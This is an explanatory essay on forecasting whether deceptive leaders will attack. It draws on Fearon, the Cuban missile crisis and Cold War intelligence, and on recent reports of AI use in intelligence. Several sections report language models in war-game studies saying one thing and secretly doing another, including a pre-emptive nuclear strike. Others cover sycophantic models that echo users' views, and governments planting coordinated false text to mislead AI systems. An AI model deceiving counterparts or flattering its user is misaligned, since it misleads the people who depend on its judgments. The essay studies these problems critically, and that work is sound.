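The warning system in the earlier example flagged 90% of real preparations for an attack. That figure depends on leaders doing little to hide their plans. But many leaders hide them carefully, and others make a show of preparing for attacks they never intend to launch. Predictions about such leaders have to be based partly on evidence that the leaders selected.

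### Why words alone reveal little

In 1914 German leaders could have asked Britain and Russia whether they would fight if Austria attacked Serbia. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon considers why such questions don't prevent wars. War harms both sides, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer to fighting, and honest answers would help them find it. But each side also wants the best terms it can get, and can often get better ones by lying.

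An example adapted from Fearon's shows how much a lie can be worth. Suppose North and South dispute something worth $100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and a war would cost each of them $20. War is worth $30 to South (half of $100, minus $20), so South would accept any settlement that gives it at least $30, and North can demand $70. If South lies and convinces North that war would cost South nothing, North will think South needs at least $50 to settle and will demand only $50 for itself, so South gains $20.

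North can work this out too. South would make the same claim whether or not it was true, so North learns nothing from it. Fearon shows that when an announcement doesn't affect either side's payoffs, the rival will generally make the same demand whatever the other side announces.

Leaders may also understate their willingness to fight to protect a surprise attack, hide a weakness or avoid looking like the aggressor. An observer therefore cannot correct for lying by assuming that every leader exaggerates.

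Fearon lists five common ways a leader can make an announcement more believable by spending resources or risking a loss: building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, supporting troops in a foreign country, and making it politically damaging at home to back down. The last works poorly for a dictator whom nobody can remove. All five help a leader make a threat believable, but they don't help an observer detect an attack that a leader is trying to hide.

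Robert Trager, in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), argues that words can be informative even when saying them seems to carry no penalty. A threat may damage two countries' relationship beyond the matter in dispute. This gives a leader who isn't willing to fight a reason to stay quiet, so a threat is some evidence of resolve. The argument applies best to countries with a relationship worth protecting, because open enemies have less to lose by threatening each other.

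Robert Jervis, another political scientist, had drawn a more general distinction in 1970 between signals and indices. Snyder explains in *Robert Jervis* that signals are easily made statements of what someone intends, while indices are evidence of likely behavior that would take too much money or effort to fake, or that is too much a part of the person or state to fake. A promise not to invade is a signal. Moving an army's fuel, ammunition and surgeons to the border is closer to an index, because an invasion needs them and moving them is expensive. But a rich government can afford to move them for show, so observers have to consider how much a particular leader would spend to mislead them.

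### What deception does to a warning

The CIA's *Study in Indications Methodology* points out that officers who warn of attacks depend heavily on inference, because they try to determine intent from observed actions. Leaders can distort that inference by hiding preparations for a real attack, which lowers the share of attacks that the warning system detects, or by staging preparations as a bluff, which raises the number of false alarms. The table shows both effects when 2% of threats lead to an attack.

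| What leaders do | Real preparations flagged | Bluffs flagged | Chance of attack after a flag | Chance of attack after no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither hide nor stage | 90% | 10% | 15.5% | 0.2% |
| Attackers hide | 30% | 10% | 5.8% | 1.6% |
| Bluffers stage | 90% | 60% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Attackers hide and bluffers stage | 30% | 60% | 1.0% | 3.4% |

When attackers hide their intentions, the absence of a flag lowers the chance of attack only slightly, from 2% to 1.6%. For the president who had carried out 3 of 12 earlier threats, the chance after no flag would be about 21%, compared with 3.6% if he hid nothing.

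If leaders who plan to attack hide their preparations and leaders who are bluffing stage them, a flag is evidence against an attack. An adviser who still used the original error rates would put the chance of attack at 15.5% after a flag, when it was 1%. After no flag, the adviser's estimate would be about fifteen times too low. The arithmetic would be correct, but the error rates would come from leaders who behaved differently.

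### Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962

On 19 September 1962, American intelligence agencies approved a joint estimate of why the Soviet Union was sending so many weapons to Cuba. The estimate, the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), concluded that the main purpose was to protect Fidel Castro's government. The analysts judged that installing nuclear missiles able to reach much of the United States would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date", but the first of those missiles had arrived in Cuba eleven days before the estimate was approved.

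The Soviet government went to great lengths to hide the missiles it was sending to Cuba. *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hansen, 2002) describes how officers wrote the plans by hand and carried every message in person. They named the operation after a river in the far north, told the troops they were going somewhere cold, and issued many of them skis and felt boots as part of the deception. An observer who used the boots to predict where the soldiers were going could have been misled.

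Soviet officials also lied directly. On 4 September the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, assured Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, that there would be no such missiles in Cuba. A week later the state news agency said that the Soviet Union had no need to put offensive nuclear weapons there. The denials continued after 14 October, when an American U-2 spy plane photographed a missile site.

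Some of the deception used true information. Planners leaked accurate reports of the missiles through Cuban exile groups that the CIA distrusted. Cuban intelligence also intercepted about 17,000 letters that mentioned Soviet troops or missiles, then let them reach Miami in late September. It expected the CIA to ignore them, and according to Hansen, the CIA did. The evidence that Cuba did this deliberately comes from one former Cuban intelligence officer, so it is less certain than the rest of the story. But the episode shows a weakness in ranking sources by their past reliability, because an opponent who knows the ranking can release the truth through a low-ranked source.

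Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote the estimate, defended it two years later in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). He explains that the analysts had no direct evidence of missiles, so they reasoned from precedent. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises, and the analysts thought those leaders must know how strongly Americans felt about Cuba. Kent writes that his staff "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

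The defense has some merit. Starting from how a government usually behaves is sound practice, and Kent says it had produced correct estimates in hundreds of cases. The analysts were also right that the United States would react strongly, and Nikita Khrushchev had to withdraw the missiles. But they expected the risk of an American reaction to deter Khrushchev, while his missile commander had advised that the missiles could be installed quickly and secretly. If Khrushchev believed this, the risk would have looked much smaller to him than to the analysts. A forecaster who expects a leader to be cautious should therefore ask how risky the plan would look to someone who expected to keep it secret.

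With hindsight, Hansen thinks that analysts trained to recognize deception would probably have uncovered the missiles long before the U-2 did. But among more than a thousand pieces of information, an internal CIA review found only eight reports from ground observers that could be linked to the missiles. Kent thought that two or three of these at most should have caused alarm, and none of those had arrived by 19 September, the date of the estimate. *HUMINT Reports Raised Suspicions about Soviet Missiles in Cuba* (Keeley, 2022) dates the first credible report to 21 September. The stronger criticism is that the analysts did not revise their estimate in the following three weeks. Kent replied that the new reports would have justified only softer wording.

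According to the Hoover Institution, analysts wrote in an earlier estimate that the Soviet Union "would almost certainly never intend to hazard its own safety" for Cuba. Khrushchev decided to send the missiles about ten weeks later. The analysts may have been right about his intentions when they wrote. He may not yet have planned to send missiles, in which case even perfect access to his mind would not have revealed the decision.

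Critics told Kent that his staff should have put themselves in the Soviet leaders' place. He answered that they always tried to, and recalled an intelligence service that had recruited former Communists to play the Kremlin's staff. The recruits produced "impeccable Marxist solutions" that no actual Soviet leader would have considered. A language model playing a leader could make the same mistake by answering as a typical member of the leader's movement would.

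### Other deceptions

Hansen mentions that the Soviet Union also trained Egyptian forces in deception before they crossed the Suez Canal in 1973. Egypt had held so many exercises near the canal that Israeli intelligence thought the final preparations for the crossing were another exercise. Like staged bluffs, repeated exercises add false alarms, so observers pay less attention to preparations for a real attack.

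In the late 1960s the scholar Barton Whaley collected many cases of deception from twentieth-century wars and found that deception usually achieved surprise. But historians are more likely to record a deception that ended in a surprise attack than one the opponent saw through early, since the attack may then never have happened. A count of known cases therefore probably overstates the success rate.

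### Which evidence leaders and analysts believe

Leaders tend to judge an opponent's intentions from different evidence than their intelligence services do. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how British officials judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how American officials under Presidents Carter and Reagan judged the Soviet Union.

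Political leaders relied heavily on personal impressions. British prime minister Neville Chamberlain and his colleagues repeatedly cited Hitler's private assurances, and meeting Mikhail Gorbachev helped change Reagan's view of Soviet intentions. Officials even treated tone of voice and mood as evidence. Intelligence services, by contrast, mainly counted weapons. In April 1938 Britain's military chiefs estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but war began in September 1939.

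Inferring intentions from weapon counts could also be circular. American analysts sometimes assumed something about Soviet intentions in order to estimate future Soviet forces, and then used that estimate as evidence of those intentions. An AI system can easily repeat this mistake if it uses an estimate without checking the assumptions behind it.

Actions that involved sacrifice or risk did not settle arguments either. When Germany moved troops into the Rhineland in 1936, some British officials took it as proof of hostile plans and others did not. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, never changed his view that the Soviet Union was expansionist, even after Gorbachev made sacrifices to reassure the West. Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, still saw Soviet leaders as opportunists after they invaded Afghanistan. Officials' existing beliefs strongly influenced which actions they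 counted as evidence.

Yarhi-Milo did not test whether leaders or intelligence services were right more often, because that would require knowing what the opponents actually intended. Relying on personal impressions worked out badly for Chamberlain and well for Reagan, but two cases cannot show which outcome is more common.

### Can people or machines detect a lie?

Experiments suggest that Chamberlain's confidence in his own judgment was misplaced. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of about 200 studies in which people judged whether someone was lying. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 47% of the lies and 61% of the true statements.

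At those rates, a listener's impression is very weak evidence of whether someone is lying. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a leader's assurance is false. That chance rises to 23% if the listener thinks it is a lie and falls to 18% if the listener believes it. Most of the experiments used strangers telling unimportant lies, so the results may not apply exactly to a head of state. But leaders have far more practice at public speaking than most of these volunteers, and may be harder to read.

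Language models are not a clear improvement. In tests that the communication researchers David Markowitz and Timothy Levine published in 2025, models were strongly biased towards labelling statements as lies in some settings and towards labelling them as true in others. Such a bias can make a detector look good. If a model labels 90% of lies and 85% of true statements as lies, its developer can truthfully advertise that it catches nine lies in ten. But if 20% of all statements are lies, a statement the model labels as a lie has only a 21% chance of being one.

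Checking a statement against facts is more promising than studying how someone makes it. U-2 photographs showed that Dobrynin's assurance about Cuba was false. No expert on body language could have determined whether it was true, and it isn't clear that Dobrynin knew it was false.

### Language models that deceive each other

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, has tested how well machines predict an opponent that can lie. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both models in a crisis assessed the situation and forecast the other's next action. Each then announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced.

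The possible actions formed a ladder, and each step had a number that the models could not see. Returning to the starting position was 0, major conventional operations 80, the first use of nuclear weapons 450, and all-out nuclear war 1,000. Payne counted an action as matching the announcement if the two were within 50 points.

| Model | Did what it announced | Went further | Stopped short | Average error in forecasting the rival | Forecast at least 200 points too low |
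|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 18% | 11% | 85 points | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 10% | 15% | 97 points | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 24% | 26% | 149 points | 8% |

Payne calls the models generally accurate predictors, but the scale makes this hard to judge. An error of 85 points exceeds the gap between returning to the starting position and launching major conventional operations. The 50-point tolerance is also generous at the lower end of the scale, where a forecast of major conventional operations would count as correct even if the rival began nuclear threats, at 125 points. A fairer test would compare the forecasts with a simple rule, such as expecting the rival to repeat its last action.

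At the low end of the ladder, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but between 200 and 500 points they went further than announced 70% of the time. Its opponents had a record of its past behavior but did not adjust. A forecaster who judged Claude's honesty mostly by small decisions would have trusted it too much on large ones, and the same could happen with a leader who keeps minor promises.

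Opponents also misjudged GPT-5.2, which was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them against the other models. In games with a deadline, it won 75% of the time and always used nuclear weapons. In one of these, it had recently announced a nuclear escalation but taken only conventional action. Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2 was bluffing and predicted a conventional mobilization, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign, which a random accident built into the game turned into all-out war. GPT-5.2's announcement on that turn matched its choice, so Gemini's mistake came from GPT-5.2's earlier restraint.

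The targets in these games were models, not people, so the error figures don't directly measure how well a machine would predict a human leader. The game's design also affects how models behave. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), AI players in a border crisis avoided war until the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, after which the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson don't know which difference from Payne's games mattered most, because they ran each version only a few times and their players could write their own moves instead of choosing from a list.

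According to Payne, earlier work on the board game Diplomacy, in which players make private deals and often break them, also found that AI systems could negotiate impressively and were prone to deceive. But a system that can deceive may not be able to recognize when a particular person is being deceptive.

A comparison with people gave weaker results. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and choices as groups of business students playing governments and organizations in a crisis. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second, after the situation had developed. Each choice had three to six options, so random guessing would have matched 17% to 33% of the time.

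The second round included only 45 decisions, and the models were choosing for themselves rather than forecasting the students' choices. Still, their explanations emphasized stability and cooperation and contained little adversarial reasoning. A model that explains its own choices this way may also be slow to recognize when someone else is using cooperative language to hide other intentions.

### Planting text for a machine to read

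A leader who knows that foreign governments consult AI systems can try to influence the systems' input by publishing speeches, official news and apparently independent articles that all support the same false account of the government's plans. The Cuban letters were an early version of this tactic, aimed at human readers.

Copies of a planted story can look like independent confirmation. Suppose a forecaster assumes that a report is three times as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if it isn't. One report would then raise a 10% chance of attack to 25%. Four independent reports would raise it to 90%, but four articles copied from one source should raise it only to 25%.

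Machines also let a deceiver test a false story before publishing it. A foreign government can put different versions to a commercial model as often as it likes and, if its opponent relies on the same model, learn which is most convincing. It cannot try out a story on the CIA's analysts and see how their estimate changes.

Some evidence suggests that models repeat planted claims. In March 2025 the company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by a network of pro-Russian websites in about a third of its tests. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues later found that chatbots did this much less often, and mainly on subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered. Both tests used older chatbots and asked about reported events rather than future decisions. But the intentions of an obscure minister and the state of a secret negotiation are also subjects with little reliable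 coverage to counter a planted story.

### When the person learns of the forecast

Leaders who learn of a forecast about their actions can change their plans. Suppose an army can cross a river at either of two equally good bridges, one northern and one southern, and the defender guards whichever bridge the forecast favors. If the forecast gives the northern bridge a 70% chance and the attacker finds out, the attacker will go south. Only a 50% forecast gives the attacker nothing to exploit, and that forecast doesn't help the defender choose.

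A forecast can also prevent the event it predicts. An adviser might give an attack an 80% chance, leading the government to reinforce the border and the foreign leader to call off the attack. The forecast then gets a poor Brier score of 0.64, even though it may have been correct when the adviser made it and may have prevented a war. An adviser whose warnings often prevent attacks will appear overconfident. Scoring such forecasts fairly requires the adviser to state the chance of attack both with and without the reinforcements, although only one of the two can be checked against what happens.

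The reaction may also come too late. On 4 September 1962, President Kennedy publicly warned that offensive missiles in Cuba would raise the gravest issues. The first missiles arrived there four days later. Since most voyages took 18 to 20 days, they were already at sea when he gave the warning.

Other forecasts help cause what they predict. In one of Payne's games, Gemini concluded that its rival was making final preparations for a nuclear attack and that "the window for preemptive action is closing". It launched an all-out nuclear strike on the fourth turn. If a government mobilizes because it expects an attack, the other side may see this as preparation for an attack and strike first. The forecast would then count as correct, even if the other side's leader had no plan to attack when the adviser made it.

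### Allowing for staged evidence

The best protection against deception is evidence that the target does not control. Months of rumors and denials in 1962 had not settled whether the Soviet Union was putting missiles in Cuba, but the 928 photographs that one U-2 pilot took in six minutes did. Several newspapers do not provide the same protection if they all rely on one government's officials. An AI system that can read only public text should therefore be less confident in its predictions about a leader who controls most of that text.

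Actions that require a sacrifice generally deserve more weight than words, and actions that the leader tried to hide deserve more than those he displayed. But an adviser can become so suspicious that every threat seems to prove hostility and every reassurance seems to be a trick, and then no evidence can change the adviser's mind. Kent warned about the related habit of predicting the worst that an opponent could do. Readers of such predictions either stop listening or are frightened into a bad decision. Telling an analyst or a model to watch for deception is also insufficient. *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007), a reappraisal of Kent's defense, concludes that "simply being aware of mental traps is not enough".

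A more practical safeguard is to give staging a probability as one possible explanation. Suppose an adviser thinks that troop movements near a border have a 20% chance of being real preparations for an attack, a 50% chance of being a staged threat, and a 30% chance of being a routine exercise. State television then shows tanks arriving, which the adviser expects in 90% of real preparations, 90% of staged threats and 60% of exercises. Later, a satellite finds ammunition stores that the army had tried to conceal, which the adviser expects in 60% of real preparations but only 10% of the other cases.

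| Explanation | At first | After the televised tanks | After the hidden ammunition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real preparations | 20% | 22% | 63% |
| Staged threat | 50% | 56% | 26% |
| Routine exercise | 30% | 22% | 11% |

The televised tanks hardly change the chance of real preparations, because a bluffing leader would show them too. The hidden ammunition nearly triples it, assuming a bluffing leader would rarely let a satellite find such stores. If the adviser thinks the leader knows when the satellite passes and would arrange the discovery in half of all staged threats, the chance of real preparations is only 31%.

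## Reports of AI use in intelligence and by heads of government

Governments already consult AI systems about foreign leaders and their countries. Outsiders know about this mainly from what officials choose to announce and what anonymous sources tell journalists.

### The CIA's virtual leaders

In January 2025 The New York Times reported that the CIA had spent two years developing a chatbot that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. According to the article, reprinted in The Star as *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), teams of analysts already combine secret and public information into leader profiles that can predict behavior, and the chatbot now helps with that work.

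The article does not say what information the virtual leaders draw on. If they rely on speeches, they will mostly reflect what the leaders want people to hear. Intercepted conversations would be better evidence. If a chatbot is built on the agency's own profiles, and an analyst has written that a certain president always backs down when threatened, the virtual president will probably back down too. This would look like support for the profile, even though the response came from the profile itself.

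Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, praised the chatbot as an app that the agency had deployed quickly and cheaply, but Nover's *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* gives no figures on how often the virtual leaders' answers matched what the real leaders did. Nover notes that the CIA also gave no details of the underlying technology, any contractors or how it keeps the conversations secure. The agency may have publicized the tool because it was trying to attract technology companies at the time.

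A virtual leader could be useful even if it doesn't predict accurately. An officer could rehearse a difficult meeting with one, much as lawyers practice on simulated justices. Linda Weissgold, a former head of analysis at the CIA, expected war-gaming to be a "killer app", according to Fortune (2024). A war game can show analysts a move they had not considered, even if the move is unlikely. But they may mistakenly remember a vivid reply in the leader's voice as a prediction, although it came with no probability.

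Companies promise forecasts as well as rehearsal. In the same article, Anshu Roy, the head of the AI company Rhombus Power, predicts that being able to forecast adversaries' actions will bring a "paradigm shift" in national security. His company's system draws on more than 5,000 streams of data in 250 languages. The amount of data does not show how accurate the forecasts are, and Roy was describing his own product.

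*CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said in mid-2026 that the agency could not wait for a "risk-free approach" to new technology, because none exists. He promised to take "smart risks" and "course correct". This policy is sensible for tools whose mistakes soon become obvious, such as translation programs, where a linguist may notice an error the same day. But a bad forecast about a leader can go unnoticed for months, and the agency would need to score many forecasts before it knew that it had anything to correct.

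*AI and Expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name William Martin, describes intelligence as a kind of delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, so they rely on an intelligence service to observe and interpret for them. By the same reasoning, an analyst who hands part of the interpretation to a machine adds a second delegation. The president then depends on a judgment that even the analyst may be unable to check, and the president may not know which parts of it came from the machine.

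### Grok and the capture of Maduro

In December 2025, President Trump spent hours questioning Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, at a private Oval Office meeting with Musk, according to a TIME profile of Trump, Cortellessa's *What Trump Has Built* (2026). The source was an unnamed official who was at the meeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026). Most of what the official described concerned Trump's presidency and legacy, but Trump also asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. American forces captured Maduro in January 2026, nine months before TIME published the profile.

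Grok described Maduro as a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator whose downfall many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. After the raid, people celebrated in the streets, and officials told TIME that Trump had come away thinking Grok was "ingenious". TIME printed no response from the White House, Musk or xAI. Other outlets soon repeated the story, including Euronews in *Did Trump order Maduro's kidnapping based on Grok's advice?* (2026) and the Peruvian newspaper Gestión in *Trump consultó a Grok sobre reacción de venezolanos* (2026), but all of them relied on TIME, so their reports do not make it more certain.

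Trump's question was about a population, which is much easier to predict than one person, and Venezuelans had little reason to hide their feelings about Maduro from the rest of the world. After the 2024 presidential election, the opposition published tally sheets from most polling stations that showed its candidate beating Maduro by about two to one. Anyone who had followed the news could have given Grok's answer. It was harder to predict whether Maduro's generals would fight, and whether Delcy Rodríguez, who took over from him, would cooperate with Washington, because that depended on what a few people had privately decided.

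The answer was also too vague to score, because "many would celebrate" would have been true even if a million people had celebrated and another million had taken up arms.

Even a clear success would have been weak evidence of Grok's accuracy. If Trump thought it equally likely that Grok answers such questions correctly 90% of the time or 60% of the time, one correct answer should raise his confidence in the higher figure from 50% to 60%. If the question was so easy that Grok would have got it right in either case, the answer should not change his opinion at all. The story may also be unrepresentative of the meeting. Trump asked questions for hours, and the official, who already knew how the raid had turned out, may have remembered the answer that came true.

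Tomazin (2026) writes in the Daily Beast article *Jaw-Dropping Way Trump, 80, Got Talked Into a War Is Leaked* that the speed of the Venezuelan operation emboldened Trump to attack Iran in the hope of another quick success. By October the Iran war had lasted seven months. Maduro was in American custody, fighting drug-trafficking charges, and Venezuelans had still not had a free election. Grok's reported answer did not cover any of these developments.

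The Daily Beast's headline goes further than the evidence. In TIME's account, Trump asked Grok the question before he ordered the raid, but he was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats and might well have ordered the raid anyway. A more serious concern is that a president impressed by a correct answer to an easy question may later trust the same chatbot on a hard one, such as whether a particular leader will surrender.

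### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military began planning to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed sources.

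The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says that an analyst had used a chatbot in preparing the report, and that the chatbot had misidentified the material on board. The military called off the operation when officials discovered the mistake. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying or where it was going, and US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the region, did not immediately comment.

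How close the military came to boarding the ship is less certain. Alex Barrientos writes in *One AI Claim About a Chinese Ship*, on the website Gadget Review, that aircraft were already in the air. He also writes that the chatbot "fabricated" the report, while The Straits Times reports that the chatbot misidentified real material. The difference matters because an analyst can catch an invented cargo by asking for the document behind it, but if the chatbot misread a real document, someone who knows the equipment has to reread it.

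Nuclear components are so rare in shipping that even a very accurate tool would raise mostly false alarms. If one suspicious cargo in 1,000 contained them, and a chatbot recognized 99% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, a flagged cargo would have only a 9% chance of containing nuclear components. That would justify a closer look, but if the analyst reports only what the ship is carrying, readers won't see the 9%. Each office that receives the report may then treat the claim as settled, because it hasn't seen the chatbot's answer and doesn't know how the analyst obtained it.

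People may also check a machine's work less carefully than they should. In research from the Wharton business school, people using language models spent less and less time checking the results and relied on the AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender", according to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026).

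Officials could find the mistake because it concerned a ship's cargo, which they could check against other records. If the chatbot had instead concluded that China's president intended to arm Iran, they would have had no manifest to check it against. They would have had to judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion, and they might not have decided before the aircraft took off.

### Models that agree with the person asking

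A chatbot can also mislead a leader without getting any facts wrong. In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns that AI may amplify leaders' biases by "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". This concern fits her earlier archival research, which showed how strongly officials' existing beliefs influenced what they accepted as evidence of an opponent's intentions.

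A president who asks a model "Why is he preparing to attack us?" has already assumed that an attack is being prepared. The model can respond with a list of real troop movements and hostile speeches but leave out that the same leader moved the same troops last year and did not attack. The president would then become more confident, even though the answer showed only that some evidence fits the existing view.

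Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with its user. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found it in five leading AI assistants, which often adjusted their answers to fit the user's stated opinion. One cause was that developers train models on people's ratings, and people sometimes rated a convincing answer that agreed with them above a correct one. A Princeton paper from February 2026, which Washington Technology quotes, tested the effect on users. It found that a popular chatbot's ordinary replies affected people much as evidence picked to confirm their beliefs did, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth".

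Neither study included questions about a foreign adversary, so they don't measure how often a model would endorse a president's theory about one. The problem could be worse with adversaries, since a model has fewer firm facts to contradict the user with. But newer models may be less agreeable than the ones tested.

The more readily a model agrees with a president, the less the president should learn from its agreement. In the table, a president who puts the chance of an attack at 60% asks three advisers whether they expect one. The first doesn't know the president's view and is right 80% of the time. The second knows it, and says yes 95% of the time when an attack is coming and 85% of the time when one isn't.

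| Adviser | Chance of attack if the adviser says yes | Chance of attack if the adviser says no |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, right 80% of the time | 86% | 27% |
| Usually agrees with the president | 63% | 33% |
| Always agrees with the president | 60% | Never says no |

A president who mistakes an agreeable adviser for an independent one will be 86% confident after hearing a yes that justifies only 63% confidence. The president should pay attention when an agreeable adviser says no, because that adviser rarely does.

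Human advisers flatter presidents too, and have better reasons to, since a president can dismiss them. But a machine is easier to test for flattery, because an aide can ask it the same question in three new conversations, while a human adviser would remember the earlier ones. The aide can say once that the leader is surely bluffing, once that he surely means it, and once give no opinion. If the model puts the probability that he means it at 25%, 65% and 40% respectively, the user's opinion alone can shift the estimate by 40 percentage points, and only the last figure is of much use.

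Relying on a model could also weaken analysts' ability to catch its mistakes. Defense One (2026) quotes a warning that AI may discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition they need to spot rare exceptions. A leader who breaks with past behavior is one such exception. But analysts' intuition can also fail without AI. In 1962, Kent's experienced analysts could not believe that Khrushchev would put missiles in Cuba.

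### Why the stories give no error rate

The Grok story became public after an answer that seemed brilliant, and the ship story after one that nearly caused a disaster. Journalists are unlikely to hear about the thousands of unremarkable answers. The two stories establish that American officials use chatbots in this work, and the second shows how a mistake can pass from one analyst to a military operation. They cannot show how often the chatbots are right. Even with ten more leaked failures, nobody could calculate an error rate without knowing how many questions officials had asked.

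The CIA could measure how accurately its virtual leaders predict what the real ones do. Analysts would have to record each question with a deadline, turn the virtual leader's reply into a probability, and write down their own forecast before reading it. Later they could score both forecasts against what the real leader did. Mandel and Barnes scored Canadian intelligence forecasts in much this way, so secrecy does not make it impossible. The analysts' own forecasts would be needed because a virtual leader that is right 80% of the time adds nothing if the analysts were already right about the same 80%.

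## Conveying uncertainty before an irreversible decision

The report on the Chinese ship gave commanders a claim about its cargo, but not the probability that the claim was true. Someone deciding whether to board a ship or start a war needs that probability. They also need to know how high it has to be before they act, which depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do.

### How high a probability has to be

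Suppose a government suspects that a neighbor is about to attack and is considering striking first. If it strikes and no attack was coming, it has started a needless war, which it counts as a loss of 40. If it waits and the attack comes, it has given up the advantage of surprise, which it counts as a loss of 10. When the probability of an attack is $p$, the expected loss is $40(1-p)$ from striking and $10p$ from waiting. The two are equal at

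$$p = \frac{40}{40+10} = 0.8$$

so the government should strike only if the probability is above 80%.

An adviser who says 85% is therefore recommending a strike, perhaps without realizing it. But suppose the adviser is poorly calibrated, and attacks they rate as 85% likely happen only 65% of the time.

| Actual chance of attack | Expected loss from striking | Expected loss from waiting | Better choice |
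|---|---|---|---|
| 85%, as stated | 6 | 8.5 | Strike |
| 65% | 14 | 6.5 | Wait |

The same error would do no harm if the threshold were 30%, because the government would strike whether the probability was 65% or 85%. Calibration matters most near the client's threshold, and an adviser seldom has enough forecasts about one leader to check calibration in that range.

Other decisions about the same threat have other thresholds. If evacuating the border towns needlessly does 10 units of harm and leaving people there during an attack does 40, the government should evacuate at any probability above 20%. A 30% chance of attack would then justify evacuating but not striking. An adviser therefore shouldn't adjust the probability out of caution. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser point out in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2014) that caution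 would push the estimate up for one decision and down for another. They think leaders should be cautious about outcomes without changing the probabilities.

### When delay is worth its cost

A government can often delay the choice and learn more. With the well-calibrated 85% forecast, striking now has an expected loss of 6. Suppose waiting a week gives the government a 50% chance of learning for certain whether an attack is coming. If it finds out, it makes no mistake and loses nothing. If it doesn't, it strikes anyway, with an expected loss of 6. Waiting therefore has an average loss of 3, so it is worthwhile if the delay itself adds a loss of less than 3.

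New information has this value only if it could change the decision. If a week of work could move the estimate only to 82% or 88%, the government would strike either way and gain nothing by waiting. Delay is also worth much less before a step the government can undo, such as putting its forces on alert, than before one it can't, such as a strike.

Sometimes waiting is irreversible. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the neighbor, whatever it intends, will hide its missiles out of reach during the week. The government would then face the expected loss from waiting, 8.5. The expected loss from a week's delay becomes 0.6 × 8.5 + 0.4 × 3, or 6.3, which is slightly worse than striking now. An adviser who says only "wait for more evidence" leaves out the risk of losing the chance to strike.

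### What "likely" means to a reader

In March 1951 American analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". An official asked Sherman Kent, one of the analysts, what odds he had in mind, and Kent said about 65%. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence with him, and found that they had meant anything from 20% to 80% by the same phrase.

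Kent proposed fixed meanings for such phrases in a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*. American agencies now have an official scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies.)

| Phrase in the directive | Directive 203 | Kent's nearest phrase |
|---|---|---|
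| Almost certain | 95–99% | 87–99% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | None |
| Likely | 55–80% | 63–87% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | 40–60% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 20–40% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | None |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | 2–12% |

A 90% forecast is "almost certain" on Kent's scale but only "very likely" on the directive's. The directive's categories are also too wide for some decisions. If a government should act above 60%, "likely" is too vague because it covers probabilities on both sides of that threshold. "Almost no chance" covers both 1% and 5%, and the scale has no term for the 0.2% chance of attack that remained in the earlier example when the warning system raised no flag. Friedman and Zeckhauser make the same complaint about the word "remote", which could mean one in ten or one in a million.

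A scale of probability words helps only if readers use it. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether they do, using sentences from the UN climate panel's reports, which also give probability words fixed meanings. In their 24-country study, published in 2014, readers interpreted the words as probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside each word brought their interpretations closer to the panel's definitions.

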